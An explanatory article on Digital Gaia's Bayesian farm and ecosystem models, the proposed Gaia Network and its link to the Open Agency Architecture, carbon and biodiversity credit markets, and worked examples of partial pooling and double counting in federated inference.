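# Digital Gaia's farm and ecosystem models as groundwork for the Gaia Network

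## What are Digital Gaia and the Gaia Network?

Digital Gaia is a company that builds probabilistic computer models of farms and conservation projects, meant to help the people who run or fund them judge how a change in practice would affect the land. Ned Harvey and Rafael Kaufmann co-founded it in 2022. The Gaia Network, a larger proposal that grew out of the same work, would be an open web of models, each tied to a specific part of the world. People and AI systems would consult these models before they act and correct them as results come in. Kaufmann and his co-author Roman Leventov proposed the network in December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, and offered the company's farm software as a prototype. The network was still a plan, and Kaufmann noted in a follow-up primer that nobody had yet deployed it on a large scale.

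### The founders

Harvey was the chief executive as of October 2024, according to Trellis' *Ned Harvey*, a speaker profile for an event that month. He had spent 12 years as a managing director at the nonprofit Rocky Mountain Institute (RMI). The notes to a podcast episode, *Digital Gaia*, call him RMI's former head, but that seems to overstate his role. Panorama Global's *Ned Harvey* lists him as a managing director and, before that, chief operating officer.

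Kaufmann is a mathematician who worked at Google for six years, and he is the lead author of both of the company's white papers. The only source for his formal title is a directory entry, The Org's *Rafael Kaufmann Nedal*, which lists him as chief technology officer since October 2021, before the company's stated founding year. The entry also lists him at Google until 2022, but in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, a talk he gave with Pranav Gupta and Jacob Taylor, Kaufmann recalled that he had left by the time their paper of the same name appeared in June 2021. The title is plausible, but I would not rely on the entry's dates.

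### Three names for one design

In the first white paper, Kaufmann called the design the Natural Intelligence Network, a collective of software agents, each rooted in one place, that would pursue both ecological recovery and prosperity. He drew on an argument from economics that someone acting on another's behalf has an incentive to cheat when the other cannot easily check up on them. Kaufmann thought people are in this position towards nature because they hold the power and the information, and the consequences of overuse arrive too slowly to restrain them. He expected land trusts and ministries to have the same problem, however sincere their leaders, so he wanted to give ecosystems economic agency of their own.

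By April 2023 the design, now called "Gaia architecture v2", had grown in scope. Kaufmann described a system for "planetary-scale decision support and automation" and contrasted it with large deep learning systems, which he criticised on safety, alignment and interpretability, among other things. The place-based agents were now called Ents. Each Ent would build its model from "skills", reusable components that encode scientific or practical knowledge and that contributors supply through GaiaHub. Ents would also learn from one another's estimates. The first generation acted as "copilots" that advised people, and Kaufmann left open the possibility that later ones would manage resources and organisations by themselves.

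The December 2023 post introduced the third name. It renamed Ents as Gaia agents, treated land as one subject among many, and presented the design as a practical route to the Open Agency Architecture, an existing proposal for safe AI. Kaufmann and Leventov also wrote that the design had been in development since 2018, four years before the company existed. Some of it is certainly older than the company, since Kaufmann and two co-authors published the essay "Gaianomics, or the self-designing Earth" in 2020. The essay is evidence of an early vision, but much weaker evidence of an early version of the 2023 protocol.

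In the comments under Kaufmann's primer, a reader named Agustín objected that the proposal seemed to come from a project unrelated to AI safety, which he thought was typical of solutions looking for problems. Leventov answered that some projects naturally serve both purposes, and pointed to the Collective Intelligence Project, which began with governance and moved to AI safety. Agustín is right that ecology came first, but a method built for farms could still be useful elsewhere. Kaufmann argues in the primer that AI safety would be a "fringe benefit" of a network that people build for other reasons.

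### How a model learns about a farm

The design rests on a few ideas from statistics, which a single farm can illustrate. The primer's invented farm, Ada's Acres, has poor soil and harvests 15 units of maize one year and 12 the next. Suppose that before those harvests Ada's model estimated the farm's long-run average yield at 18, with a standard deviation of 3. This estimate is called the prior. Suppose also that weather and luck make single harvests vary around the long-run average with a standard deviation of 3. Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by its precision. Here the prior and the two harvests are equally precise, so the new estimate, called the posterior, is the mean of 18, 15 and 12, which is 15, and the standard deviation shrinks to about 1.7. The posterior then serves as the prior for the next year.

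Free energy is a score for such estimates, and lower is better. If x is the unknown average yield, p(x) the prior and q(x) the estimate under test, then

F = −E_q[ln p(harvests | x)] + D_KL(q(x) ‖ p(x)).

The first term measures misfit, or how poorly the estimate predicts the harvests that Ada actually got. The second measures complexity, or how far the estimate has moved from the prior. For Ada's farm the numbers come out like this:

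| Estimate of average yield | Misfit | Complexity | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 ± 3 (keep the prior) | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 15 ± 1.7 (the posterior) | 4.9 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| 13.5 ± 0.5 (trust only the harvests) | 4.3 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

The last row fits the two harvests best but does not get the best score, because two harvests are too little data to justify that much confidence. No estimate scores lower than the exact posterior. In a model with thousands of parameters, the exact posterior is usually impossible to compute, so the software searches for an estimate with low free energy instead. Kaufmann calls the drop in the score, about 2 here, free energy reduction, and he wants to use it as the network's unit of account for the value of information.

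A causal model adds the ability to answer "what if" questions, such as what would happen if Ada planted a new strain of maize on her own land. To do this, the model has to specify what influences what. In the primer's example, strain, soil and rainfall all affect yield. The toy data cover four fields over two years, with an average yield of about 16 for the two fields of ordinary maize and about 36 for the two with the new strain. Soil cannot explain the gap, since each strain had one good field and one bad one. The new strain also yielded more despite drier fields on average. But no field grew both strains, so attributing the gap to the strain means assuming that the farmers who grew the new one aren't simply better at growing maize.

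Active inference, a theory that began as an account of the brain, uses the same score for acting as well as learning. An agent can lower its free energy by revising its estimates to fit the data, or by acting to bring the data closer to what it prefers. It compares plans by their expected free energy, which is lower for plans that are likely to lead to preferred outcomes and for plans that would reduce uncertainty. If Ada's model leaves it unclear whether a cover crop would help her soil, planting a trial strip might score better than planting the whole farm, because the result would improve later decisions.

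Kaufmann's main published work on this theory predates the company. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) describes a simulation of two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had to work out its position from a one-bit chemical signal, which one agent sensed well and the other very poorly. Each had a private target and a target it shared with its partner. The researchers tested two abilities separately, together and with neither, running each of the four conditions 180 times. "Theory of mind" let the weak agent draw on its partner's movements, and "goal alignment" made both agents drop their private targets. Theory of mind alone sped up the weak agent but did not improve the collective score, a free energy computed over many copies of the pair. Goal alignment alone improved the collective score, but the weak agent did worse than it had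 with theory of mind. The two together gave the best results for both the weak agent and the collective score. The model is small and exploratory, and the researchers assigned the shared goals, so it does not show that agents would find common goals on their own. In the later talk, Kaufmann called the modelling "pretty outdated", though he stood by the results, and said that this line of work eventually led him to leave Google and start a company.

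### The Gaia Network and the Open Agency Architecture

On the Gaia Network, Ada's farm would have its own Gaia agent, a model of the farm connected to its data and to the actions available there. Other agents would cover other farms, or something more general such as global food supply. Kaufmann and Leventov compare the network to the web, with models in place of pages and a shared Gaia protocol in place of the rules browsers use to fetch pages. In the primer's account of the exchange, by Kaufmann, a modeller takes a quantity that other models also contain, such as the yield gain from a new maize strain, and labels it with its name in a common vocabulary. The software then fetches everyone's current estimates of that quantity, pools them into roughly a weighted average and uses the result as the prior. After the harvest it publishes an updated estimate, while the harvest records stay on the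 farm. Statisticians call the effect partial pooling, because each farm's estimate draws on the others without the model treating all farms as the same. Learning jointly in this way without sharing raw data is called federated inference.

The network doesn't require everyone to agree on a single model. Two agronomists could publish rival models of maize yields, and Ada's agent would use whichever predicted her harvests better. The pooled estimate can also differ between agents, since each decides how much weight to give each contributor, for instance by how far past contributions reduced free energy. Kaufmann expects these weights to converge as evidence about good and bad contributors accumulates. The argument, still informal, is roughly that bad models add noise without erasing good ones, because the network only appends to its records, and that a more accurate network attracts more people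 who want to keep it accurate.

The Open Agency Architecture comes from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, and Eric Drexler, among others, according to LessWrong's page on the idea, *Open Agency Architecture*. The post by davidad, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, dates from 20 December 2022, exactly a year before the Gaia post. His design separates three jobs that a single AI system might otherwise do at once: learning a model of the world and what people want from it, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Humans would have to understand the world model as well as they understand existing science. An algorithm would then prove, with high confidence, that a plan stays within agreed safety limits across a whole set of possible models, in case any single one is wrong. In March 2024 davidad marked the post as largely outdated by his next project,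 Safeguarded AI, which the British research funder ARIA backs with £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme narrowed its focus to verification tools and cybersecurity in May 2026, and davidad is now an adviser.

Both proposals would check an AI system's plans against a model of the world. The Open Agency Architecture can't work until that model is complete and formal enough to prove things about. The Gaia Network is supposed to grow out of many applications that are useful on their own, and it doesn't require a full formal specification at the start, although Kaufmann and Leventov allow that people could tighten it later. They also keep modelling and acting together in one agent, so Ada's next harvest tests the model that recommended her crop. However, a Gaia agent would offer only an estimated probability of harm, not a proof. An error in that estimate gives a farmer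 a bad season, after which the model improves, but after a catastrophic action by an AI system there may be no chance to learn from the error.

In a reply to Agustín, Leventov agreed that the chances of overall success and of uptake were low, and he called the "cold start" problem huge. He said the network would not be feasible unless AI tools did most of the work, and he thought the Open Agency Architecture depended on such help even more. He preferred that start-ups build separate applications first and discuss a common protocol only once sharing information had become plainly valuable to them. Under that plan, a farmer like Ada has to benefit from her model before there is a network to join.

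## What problem did Digital Gaia set out to solve for farms and conservation projects?

Digital Gaia hoped its models would bring money to the people who used them. Companies and donors say they want to fund farms that store carbon in their soil and communities that keep forests standing. Digital Gaia thought that little of this money arrives because small projects can't prove their effect on the environment cheaply or convincingly. According to its pitch, these projects can either hire an established verifier, which charges a lot and doesn't explain its methods, or skip verification and lose many potential funders. Digital Gaia also forecast that demand for carbon credits and similar certificates would soon reach trillions of dollars a year, and it saw certification as the main obstacle to getting that money to projects.

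Kaufmann went further in the comments under Kaufmann and Leventov's *Gaia Network* (2023), the post that proposed the network. After talking to many people in farming, climate and conservation, he had concluded that the lack of transparent, unbiased measurement is "the reason" humanity invests so little in nature. This is much harder to support than the claim that the lack of measurement is one obstacle among several.

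### How a project earns a credit

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. The *Carbon Projects info sheet* (2024) from Preferred by Nature, which audits such projects, describes the usual steps for earning credits. In a step called validation, auditors read the project's plans and visit the site to check them against the rules of a carbon programme. The project registers with the programme, carries out its plan and monitors the results. Auditors then verify the results, and the programme issues the credits. A buyer who uses a credit to offset emissions "retires" it, so nobody can use it again.

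Much of the difficulty is working out what would have happened without the project. Suppose Ada, the farmer in the primer's example, plants cover crops and her soil gains 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it would have gained 30 tonnes anyway, that is her baseline, and only the other 70 are "additional". Nobody can measure the baseline directly, because Ada did plant the cover crops. She should also claim less if her maize harvest falls and a neighbour ploughs up grassland to make up the difference ("leakage"). If a later owner ploughs the soil and releases the carbon, the benefit wasn't permanent.

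Audits are harder for small projects to afford. In *High-integrity forest carbon credits*, Angel, Pérez Lara and colleagues (2026) assumed an average price of $3.65 per credit for forest projects in Colombia. At that price, Ada's 70 credits would earn her about $256, which is unlikely to cover even one auditor's visit. A forest project with a million credits can spread a similar cost over many more credits.

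Biodiversity credits have the further problem of lacking a standard unit like the tonne used for carbon credits. OECD's *Biodiversity credits* notes that there is no agreed definition, though an influential one requires a measured improvement that is durable and additional. According to Dialogue Earth's *The tangle of biodiversity credits*, one standard issues a credit for each 1% increase in biodiversity per hectare per year, while a Brazilian developer issues one for looking after a hectare of jaguar habitat for a year, whatever the outcome.

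Digital Gaia's *The Impact Integrity Manifesto*, a draft the company circulated for comment, called this system opaque because certifiers often keep their methods behind paywalls, or publish long PDFs without the spreadsheets and code outsiders need to rerun the calculation. It called the rules static because they fix in advance which practices and data sources count, whatever the local conditions. It also objected that a retired credit stays valid even if someone later shows that the project overstated its effect.

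That last complaint needs qualification. Cercarbono (2026), a Colombian certifier, describes a reserve to cover stored carbon that later escapes, and it issues no further credits to a project until the project has made up the loss. But these rules don't correct an original baseline that was too generous, which also worried Digital Gaia.

### What the company offered, and to whom

The main product was to be a "proof of impact" credit. Software would estimate a project's impact, issue credits based on that estimate and revise it whenever new evidence came in. It would also forecast future impact, so that investors could fund a project before it had results. Digital Gaia's *Impact Certificates [Proposals Wanted]*, a funding request on the forum of the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, also proposed credits graded by certainty, such as 99.99% certainty that a project had removed one tonne of carbon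 dioxide.

Ada's farm shows why a grade like this could be worth money. If the model estimates her additional carbon at 70 tonnes with a standard deviation of 15, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 99.99% chance that the true figure is above 14 tonnes, so she could sell 14 credits of the top grade. If better evidence halves the standard deviation, she could sell 42, though she has stored no more carbon than before. These probabilities assume the model is right. More soil samples would narrow the estimate of what her soil gained, but they wouldn't correct a bad guess about what it would have gained anyway. Constant revision also means that a credit can lose value after someone has bought it.

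Aera Force, an investment collective that runs as a DAO (an online organisation whose members make decisions jointly), described a slightly different product, calling Digital Gaia a future "decentralized sustainability rating agency". Unlike existing ratings, its scores would keep up with local conditions, new science and changes in climate policy. Aera Force expected carbon marketplaces to use the scores and new projects to raise their first funding with them.

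The company offered a farming "copilot" that combined its land models with ChatGPT. Gitcoin's page for the company, *Digital Gaia*, listed its target customers as developers of large land projects, environmental marketplaces and exchanges. The aim of Digital Gaia's *GaiaHub* was to help a billion farmers become more financially and environmentally sustainable.

These products depend on a model of how practices affect the land. Kaufmann gave two examples of questions that he thought existing tools couldn't answer in a way outsiders could trust. A credit buyer would ask why you assumed that this hectare captured so many tonnes of carbon, and a farmer would ask why you recommended soybeans in rotation with alfalfa over maize alone. Kaufmann expected the first farmers to benefit from models built on published research and field reports, even before there were other farms to pool estimates with.

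### Where an assessment gets its legitimacy

Buyers normally trust a credit because they trust whoever signed it off. In its funding request, Digital Gaia argued that a single verdict from an authority works poorly for nature, because a project's effects unfold over years and depend on local conditions. It wanted legitimacy to come from the scientific method. Anyone could contribute evidence, an algorithm would weigh it by Bayesian inference, and the company would publish the trail of inferences. A sceptic could rerun the calculation with a less generous baseline and see how many fewer credits the project would earn. GaiaHub's contribution rules applied a modest version of this idea. Contributors were expected to give a source for every prior and structural assumption, preferably a dataset, otherwise a paper or a written statement from an identifiable expert.

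This is a good way to catch mistakes in reasoning, but it does less about false data. If Ada reports a cover crop that she never planted, everyone who reruns the calculation will get the same wrong answer. The company responded by cross-checking reports against other data and rewarding people who exposed errors. Someone still has to decide which models and contributors to believe. Drawing on experience with carbon markets, the OECD chapter recommends government oversight from the start and independent verification. An open trail would make both easier, so it seems better to use it to help auditors than to replace them.

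### The money on record

Digital Gaia asked for $200,000 to finish a first product within three to six months. The company said it already had proofs of concept for much of the core system and the apps. Aera Force announced an investment but didn't state the amount. The Gitcoin round raised $143.70 from 20 people and $4,058.76 from matching pools that top up small donations, for a total of about $4,200, or 2% of the $200,000.

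None of this money came from customers, so we can infer little from it about whether farmers or credit buyers wanted the product. It is consistent with Kaufmann and Leventov's statement in December 2023 that funding constraints had kept them from turning Fangorn, the modelling engine, into a production-ready platform.

### Is measurement what holds these markets back?

Part of the diagnosis is well supported. WRI, an environmental research organisation, argued in an article updated in March 2026 that current ways of tracking restoration are neither scalable nor cost-effective. Certification often requires farmers to sign long agreements and pay for field checks, which works badly in countries with many smallholders, such as Kenya and Rwanda. Funders also face real uncertainty. In Africa's semi-arid regions, fewer than half of planted trees survive, while the best projects keep over 80% alive,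 and a distant funder can't easily tell which projects are which. But WRI also blames slow returns and financiers' preference for large, well-known organisations, even though local groups tend to do the work better.

Measurement is also getting cheaper without anything like the Gaia Network. In preliminary results from WRI, an AI model that counts trees in aerial and satellite images was 80% as accurate as field measurement, at 3% of the cost. Counting trees is much narrower than what Digital Gaia had in mind, since a count can't show how many of the trees would have grown anyway.

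Buyers seem to value quality in carbon credits. Sylvera's *State of Carbon Credits 2025* found that better-rated credits from tree planting and restoration sold for about $26 a tonne, against $14 for lower-quality ones, and that top-tier credits were in short supply for the third year running. Sylvera sells carbon data, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Carbon Direct's *Key trends in the 2026 voluntary carbon market* (2026) also describes a persistent glut of poor credits.

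The forecast of trillions looks far worse. Sylvera valued the credits retired in 2025 at $1.04 billion and contracts for future delivery at $12.3 billion. The market for biodiversity credits is much smaller. Buyers spent $20,000 on them in February 2026 and about $10 million in total up to then, according to Carbon Pulse's *Voluntary biodiversity credit sales seen at $10 mln, February deals just $20k* (2026). Carbon Pulse's *Voluntary biodiversity credit sales could approach $3.5 mln in 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic projection, though that total would still be small.

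Bad measurement could be the cause of weak demand. A researcher told Dialogue Earth that buyers face more than fifty schemes and that the checking involved is "just too heavy". But he also said that most buyers don't yet see a direct commercial benefit, and better measurement wouldn't give them one.

Australia's Reef Credits help to separate the two explanations because their unit is clear. One credit stands for a kilogram of dissolved nitrogen, or 538 kilograms of fine sediment, kept out of the water around the Great Barrier Reef. The OECD chapter reports that buyers had retired 41,000 of the 47,000 credits issued by mid-2024. But finding more buyers was hard, since companies had little reason to buy beyond social responsibility, and the Queensland government stepped in and promised to buy AUD 10 million worth. At the reported price of AUD 100, that would pay for 100,000 credits, more than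 twice as many as the scheme had issued. The evidence from Canada is more mixed. The government spent about CAD 5 million over three years on a pilot that gave businesses official certificates for funding conservation, and it had four projects under way. Its evaluators found that high demand hadn't materialised and that the method for estimating benefits couldn't handle many projects.

Governments can do a lot to create demand for carbon credits. In Colombia, companies could avoid part of the carbon tax, which was $5.96 a tonne in 2024, by buying domestic credits. Angel and colleagues identify this rule as a key driver of the Colombian market. At their assumed price of $3.65 a tonne, a company would save over $2 on each tonne, regardless of how well the forest was measured.

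They also show what can go wrong where demand exists. They compiled records of 218 forest carbon projects and found that 92% of the area lay on the land of Indigenous, Afro-descendant and other local communities. Using press reports, they identified 37 projects with conflicts. One conflict was about emissions reductions and 36 were about community rights: who holds the land, who gets the money, whether intermediaries have conflicts of interest and who may agree to a project on a community's behalf. A more accurate model wouldn't settle who owns a forest. I wouldn't read the single emissions conflict as evidence that the carbon accounting is sound, though, since a journalist can find a land dispute more easily than an inflated baseline. The researchers also found 1.6 million hectares where projects overlap with protected areas, which raises doubts about additionality.

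Their 20 interviews do support Digital Gaia on one point, the problem of high upfront costs. These costs push communities towards outside developers, who then have most of the power in negotiations. Cheaper certification could reduce that dependence somewhat. Permanence is harder to solve, because a model that monitors a forest continuously can detect a fire or a new road, but someone still has to protect the trees or pay for the loss.

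On this evidence, measurement is a barrier, particularly for small projects, but Kaufmann was wrong to call it "the reason" for underinvestment. *Biodiversity credits* (2025), a review that drew on 34 pilot projects, also found much uncertainty about how and when such credits could help conservation.

### Savimbo and the conventional route

Savimbo was the most notable partner in Digital Gaia's 2023 demonstration, which used data from projects in Colombia. Savimbo describes itself as a social enterprise made by and for Indigenous Peoples and local communities. It sells biodiversity, carbon, tree and water credits, as well as ecotourism and crops. One partner community, in the Amazonian region of Putumayo, protects 14,000 hectares and has given up hunting there.

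Savimbo also developed its own method for biodiversity credits and sought approval for it through the conventional system. Cercarbono approved it in August 2024, the first such method it had accepted, according to Carbon Pulse's *Cercarbono approves first biodiversity credit methodology* (2024). The method relies on indicator species, whose presence is a sign of the wider habitat's health. Savimbo has mostly used jaguars, though each region has 20 to 30 species to choose from. Community members photograph or film the animal in a set area over a set period, according to Mongabay's *Colombia voluntary biodiversity credit methodology is first to be approved* (2024). A unit represents one hectare conserved for one month, with the ecosystem's condition reported on a scale from 0 to 1. Cercarbono doesn't allow buyers to use the credits as offsets.

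This counts against the manifesto's portrayal of certifiers as leaving no room for local approaches. Savimbo designed the method with Indigenous representatives from 25 countries, made it open-source and got it approved about eight months after public consultation began. The complaint about slowness has more support. Savimbo (2024) announced in December that its Villagarzón pilot was the world's first certified biodiversity credit project. But according to Carbon Pulse's *Cercarbono is set to issue first ever biodiversity credits to Colombian project* (2025), Cercarbono was only about to issue its first biodiversity credits in August 2025, a year after it approved the method.

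Approval doesn't create buyers either. Mark Opel of the advocacy group Campaign for Nature told Mongabay that he didn't know Savimbo's method but doubted any method could fix the underlying problems with these credits. He called the credits a distraction from public funding.

Neither Carbon Pulse nor Mongabay mentions Fangorn in describing the method, and Savimbo's success with Cercarbono isn't evidence for Digital Gaia's software. The method and the software also address different questions. A photograph of a jaguar shows that a forest still supports jaguars, but it can't show by itself what would have happened to them without the project. Digital Gaia needed a causal model of the land to answer that question.

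## How did Digital Gaia's software model a piece of land?

Fangorn, the company's modelling engine, gave each piece of land its own small causal model. Kaufmann and Leventov outline the procedure in an appendix to *Gaia Network*. It starts with a polygon on a map, such as a farm's boundary, and a "node", Fangorn's version of a Gaia agent. The node picks a model and data sources that suit the place, estimates the model's unknown quantities and predicts how the land will change. It also recommends actions if the model supports this. It then shares its estimates with other nodes.

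### From a polygon to a forecast

A node builds its model from skills, which are reusable parts supplied by contributors. In the April 2023 white paper, Kaufmann defines a skill as a function that contains random variables. Each skill specifies which quantities are uncertain, the prior beliefs about them, and how they produce the data.

Suppose one skill describes the soil on Ada's farm (the numbers here are invented). Each year the soil keeps a share h of the carbon in the plant matter left on the field, P, and loses a share k of the carbon already in the ground, C:

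yearly change in soil carbon = h × P − k × C

With C at 50 tonnes per hectare, P at 4 tonnes, h at 0.3 and k at 0.02, the soil gains 0.2 tonnes a year. A cover crop that raises P to 6 tonnes increases the gain to 0.8 tonnes, so the crop accounts for 0.6 tonnes of that gain.

Ada doesn't know h or k, so the skill has a prior for each and the engine estimates both from her data. Fangorn did this with NumPyro, a Python library for probabilistic programming. The modeller writes down how causes produce data, and the library infers the likely causes from the data. For simple models there is an exact formula, like the one that gave Ada's average maize yield. For others, the engine can draw thousands of plausible parameter values (Markov chain Monte Carlo), or take a simple shape such as a bell curve and adjust it until its free energy is as low as possible (stochastic variational inference). Variational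 inference is usually faster, but it tends to understate the uncertainty.

Even good inference may not show how much of a gain the cover crop caused, which is the most important question. Suppose Ada measures a gain of 0.8 tonnes after planting hers. An h of 0.3 and a k of 0.02 fit this exactly, but so do an h of 0.2 and a k of 0.008. In the second case, the cover crop added only 0.4 tonnes, and the other 0.4 would have come without it. Ada can't tell from this measurement which pair is right, because she has no comparable field without the crop. Her answer will depend heavily on published research and on estimates from other farms.

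In Kaufmann's design, a node also assigns probabilities to the skills and to ways of connecting them. If two skills describe decay differently, the node can keep both and give more weight to the one that explains the data better. A shared vocabulary, or ontology, ensures that "soil carbon" means the same thing in both. Kaufmann wrote that the company had implemented a first generation of this design. It isn't clear, though, whether nodes in the 2023 demonstration weighed competing skills in this way or only looked up a suitable model for their location.

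To recommend anything, the model needs a quantity that people can change, such as P, and a preferred outcome. Kaufmann and Leventov describe a node's target as land that "wants to be" a healthy ecosystem. In active inference, this means someone has written healthy states into the model as its preferred outcome. Whoever writes the preference has a lot of influence, because two nodes with the same forecast could give Ada opposite advice if the preferred outcome is high soil carbon in one and a large maize harvest in the other.

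### How an outsider could check a result

After each run, the engine saves the model, the conditions it ran under and the updated estimates to a database that allows additions but no deletions. It computes each entry's address from the entry's contents, so an entry with an altered baseline gets a different address. Cryptographic signatures tie individual fields to whoever signed them. An auditor could then pick entries at random and rerun them.

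But rerunning a calculation requires the data, and Kaufmann wanted raw data to stay with its owners. He suggested using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs, but only "when feasible". Producing such proofs for heavy statistical computations takes a lot of computing power, so an auditor with permission to see the data seems more realistic.

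### GPT-4 and the Savimbo demonstration

Digital Gaia built its demonstration in the first half of 2023 with Savimbo, the Colombian conservation enterprise, as its main partner. It also worked with agronomists, soil scientists and marketplaces for impact certificates. Much of what these people know about land exists only in their heads, in papers or in field reports, so Digital Gaia had to turn it into equations. Through a series of ChatGPT conversations, the company used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to help distil this knowledge into code in Fangorn's own modelling language, which is based on NumPyro. The resulting model tracked the land over time and linked local quantities to more general ones.

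Digital Gaia produced its estimates by fitting this code to data from the projects' own reports and from public satellites. The output assessed a project's past and likely future performance for investors, donors and credit buyers, in a versioned form that software could verify.

This seems a sensible way to use a language model. An agronomist can read the code line by line, and if GPT-4 suggests a poor prior for the decay rate k, enough good data will correct it. Omissions are harder to fix. If the code has no term for fire, the node can't attribute a loss of carbon to fire and will attribute it to something else, such as faster decay. Kaufmann and Leventov note in a footnote that a model that excludes a possibility from the start can't learn about it from any amount of evidence. They want nodes to compare different model structures, but that only helps if someone has supplied one that includes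 fire. They don't report how often the experts found mistakes in GPT-4's drafts, so it is hard to know how much checking this method needs.

### GaiaHub and the hemp farm

GaiaHub's list of acceptable sources could at least catch invented numbers. Digital Gaia ranked datasets first, then papers, then experts' written statements, which could be as simple as a copy of an email exchange. It wanted datasets to have a traceable origin, and contributors were to save snapshots of datasets and papers so that a source couldn't change or disappear unnoticed. Language models aren't on the list, so if GPT-4 produced a growth rate from its training, a contributor would have to find an acceptable source for it.

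Digital Gaia planned three "modeler's labs", where contributors could alter a model, run it on the same data and see how the predictions changed. Only one was available. It was a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, and it used data from Roots & Culture, a company that grows oil-rich hemp in soil under lamps in Virginia. Digital Gaia said the other two labs, for outdoor farming and agroforestry, were coming, and it asked for people with expert knowledge and detailed field data to help build them.

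An indoor farm is a good place to start because the grower controls the light and there is no weather to account for. For the same reason, a model can't learn much from it about a farm like Ada's. Digital Gaia acknowledged that sunlight and weather would have to wait for the outdoor lab, and that cacao and the effect of koalas on vegetation would have to wait for the agroforestry lab. The public lab therefore covered very different conditions from the community-led projects in Colombia. Kaufmann and Leventov offered the source code and notebooks for the Savimbo demonstration on request.

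### An invented example of partial pooling

Fangorn nodes exchanged estimates along the same hierarchy as the model. A farm's node could pass on what it had learned about the region, and other farms in the region could start from there. Here is an invented example with two farms, in tonnes of soil carbon gained per hectare per year:

- regional mean: μ ~ N(1.0, 0.5²)
- true gain on one farm: θ ~ N(μ, 0.3²)
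- measurement on that farm: y ~ N(θ, e²)

N(m, s²) stands for a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Farm A measures 0.8 with an error e of 0.2, and Farm B measures 2.0 with an error of 0.6. Two independent estimates, a ± s and b ± t, combine as Ada's maize harvests did, with precisions of 1/s² and 1/t²:

mean = (a/s² + b/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/s² + 1/t²)

Without information from A, both the regional mean and the difference between that mean and B's land are uncertain, so B's starting estimate is 1.0 ± √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 1.0 ± 0.58. Combining this with the measurement of 2.0 ± 0.6 gives 1.49 ± 0.42.

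A's measurement is also evidence about the region, with an uncertainty of √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. Combining 0.8 ± 0.36 with the prior of 1.0 ± 0.5 gives a regional mean of 0.87 ± 0.29. A sends B those two numbers but not its soil data. B now starts from 0.87 ± √(0.29² + 0.3²), or 0.87 ± 0.42, and its final estimate is 1.24 ± 0.34.

If B also shares its evidence with A, the results are as follows:

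| | Farm A | Farm B | Regional mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement only | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 2.00 ± 0.60 | none |
| Measurement and prior | 0.82 ± 0.19 | 1.49 ± 0.42 | 0.87 ± 0.29 from A, 1.36 ± 0.40 from B |
| Both farms' evidence | 0.88 ± 0.19 | 1.24 ± 0.34 | 1.05 ± 0.27 |

B benefits far more than A, whose measurement was already good. B's estimate also ends up further from B's own measurement, which is normal for this method. As *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains, partial pooling makes a model fit each group's existing data less closely but predict new data more reliably.

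The benefit depends on the assumption that farms vary by only 0.3. If they varied by 1.0, A's result would only move B's estimate from 1.78 to 1.76. A farm whose measurement is high by chance might also have a reason to stay out of the network. If B could sell only the carbon it was 95% sure of, it could sell 0.80 tonnes per hectare on its own but only 0.67 after pooling, despite the smaller uncertainty.

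The example also assumes every estimate follows a bell curve. A mean and a standard deviation can badly misrepresent a lopsided posterior, and *Federated Learning with shrinkr*, a guide to software that pools summaries from separate sites, tells users to check for this.

### When evidence returns to its sender

This works because each farm's evidence counts once. If A's estimate of the regional mean came back to it through the network and A treated it as new evidence, A would combine 0.87 ± 0.29 with its own 0.8 ± 0.36 again and get 0.84 ± 0.23. Its uncertainty about the region would fall from 0.29 to 0.23 without another soil sample. After counting the same evidence ten times, A would be at 0.81 ± 0.11.

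Engineers who merge estimates from several sensors or robots have the same problem. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) call it "rumor propagation" or "double counting" in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*. In one solution, described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), each participant shares only what it has added to a common prior. A would send 0.8 ± 0.36 instead of 0.87 ± 0.29, B would send 2.0 ± 0.67, and anyone could combine both with the prior to get the correct 1.05 ± 0.27. For this to work, everyone has to agree on the prior, and each participant has to track whose evidence it has already counted.

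Covariance intersection is a safer way to combine two estimates when nobody knows how much their evidence overlaps. It takes a weighted average of their precisions, whereas the ordinary formula adds them. Combining two copies of 0.87 ± 0.29 then gives 0.87 ± 0.29 again, so repeating the same evidence can't make anyone more confident. But Funk and colleagues point out that the method is often too cautious. For the regional mean, it could never reduce the uncertainty below ± 0.29, even though A and B have separate evidence.

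Kaufmann doesn't explain how Fangorn dealt with this. The pooling step in his primer is roughly an average, so pooling two copies of one estimate wouldn't by itself reduce the uncertainty. But A would count a measurement twice if it then used that measurement to update a pooled estimate that already included it. Kaufmann also expected the network to pass on every change eventually, however small, so evidence could return to its source by many routes.

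The append-only record might help, since a node could in principle trace where an estimate came from and remove its own contribution. I would start there, but Kaufmann doesn't describe a fix. The white paper cites a 2023 paper by Markovic, Champion and Kaufmann as forthcoming for the inference scheme, but that paper doesn't seem to have come out.

### Why pooling doesn't cure biased reports

Pooling reduces random error, because measurements that are too high and too low partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the farms share. Suppose the true regional mean is 1.0, but every farm overstates its gain by 0.5, perhaps because credits depend on it. With 100 farms that each claim the same precision as A, the pooled estimate would be about 1.50 ± 0.04. Adding more farms would shrink the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 0.5 too high.

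A modeller can add an unknown bias b to the model, but the reports then determine only the sum μ + b. A regional mean μ of 1.0 with a bias of 0.5 fits them as well as a mean of 1.5 with no bias. Kaufmann wanted nodes to estimate how accurate their data were, which could expose a single farm whose reports differ from its neighbours'. If every farm exaggerates by the same amount, detecting the bias requires an independent measurement.

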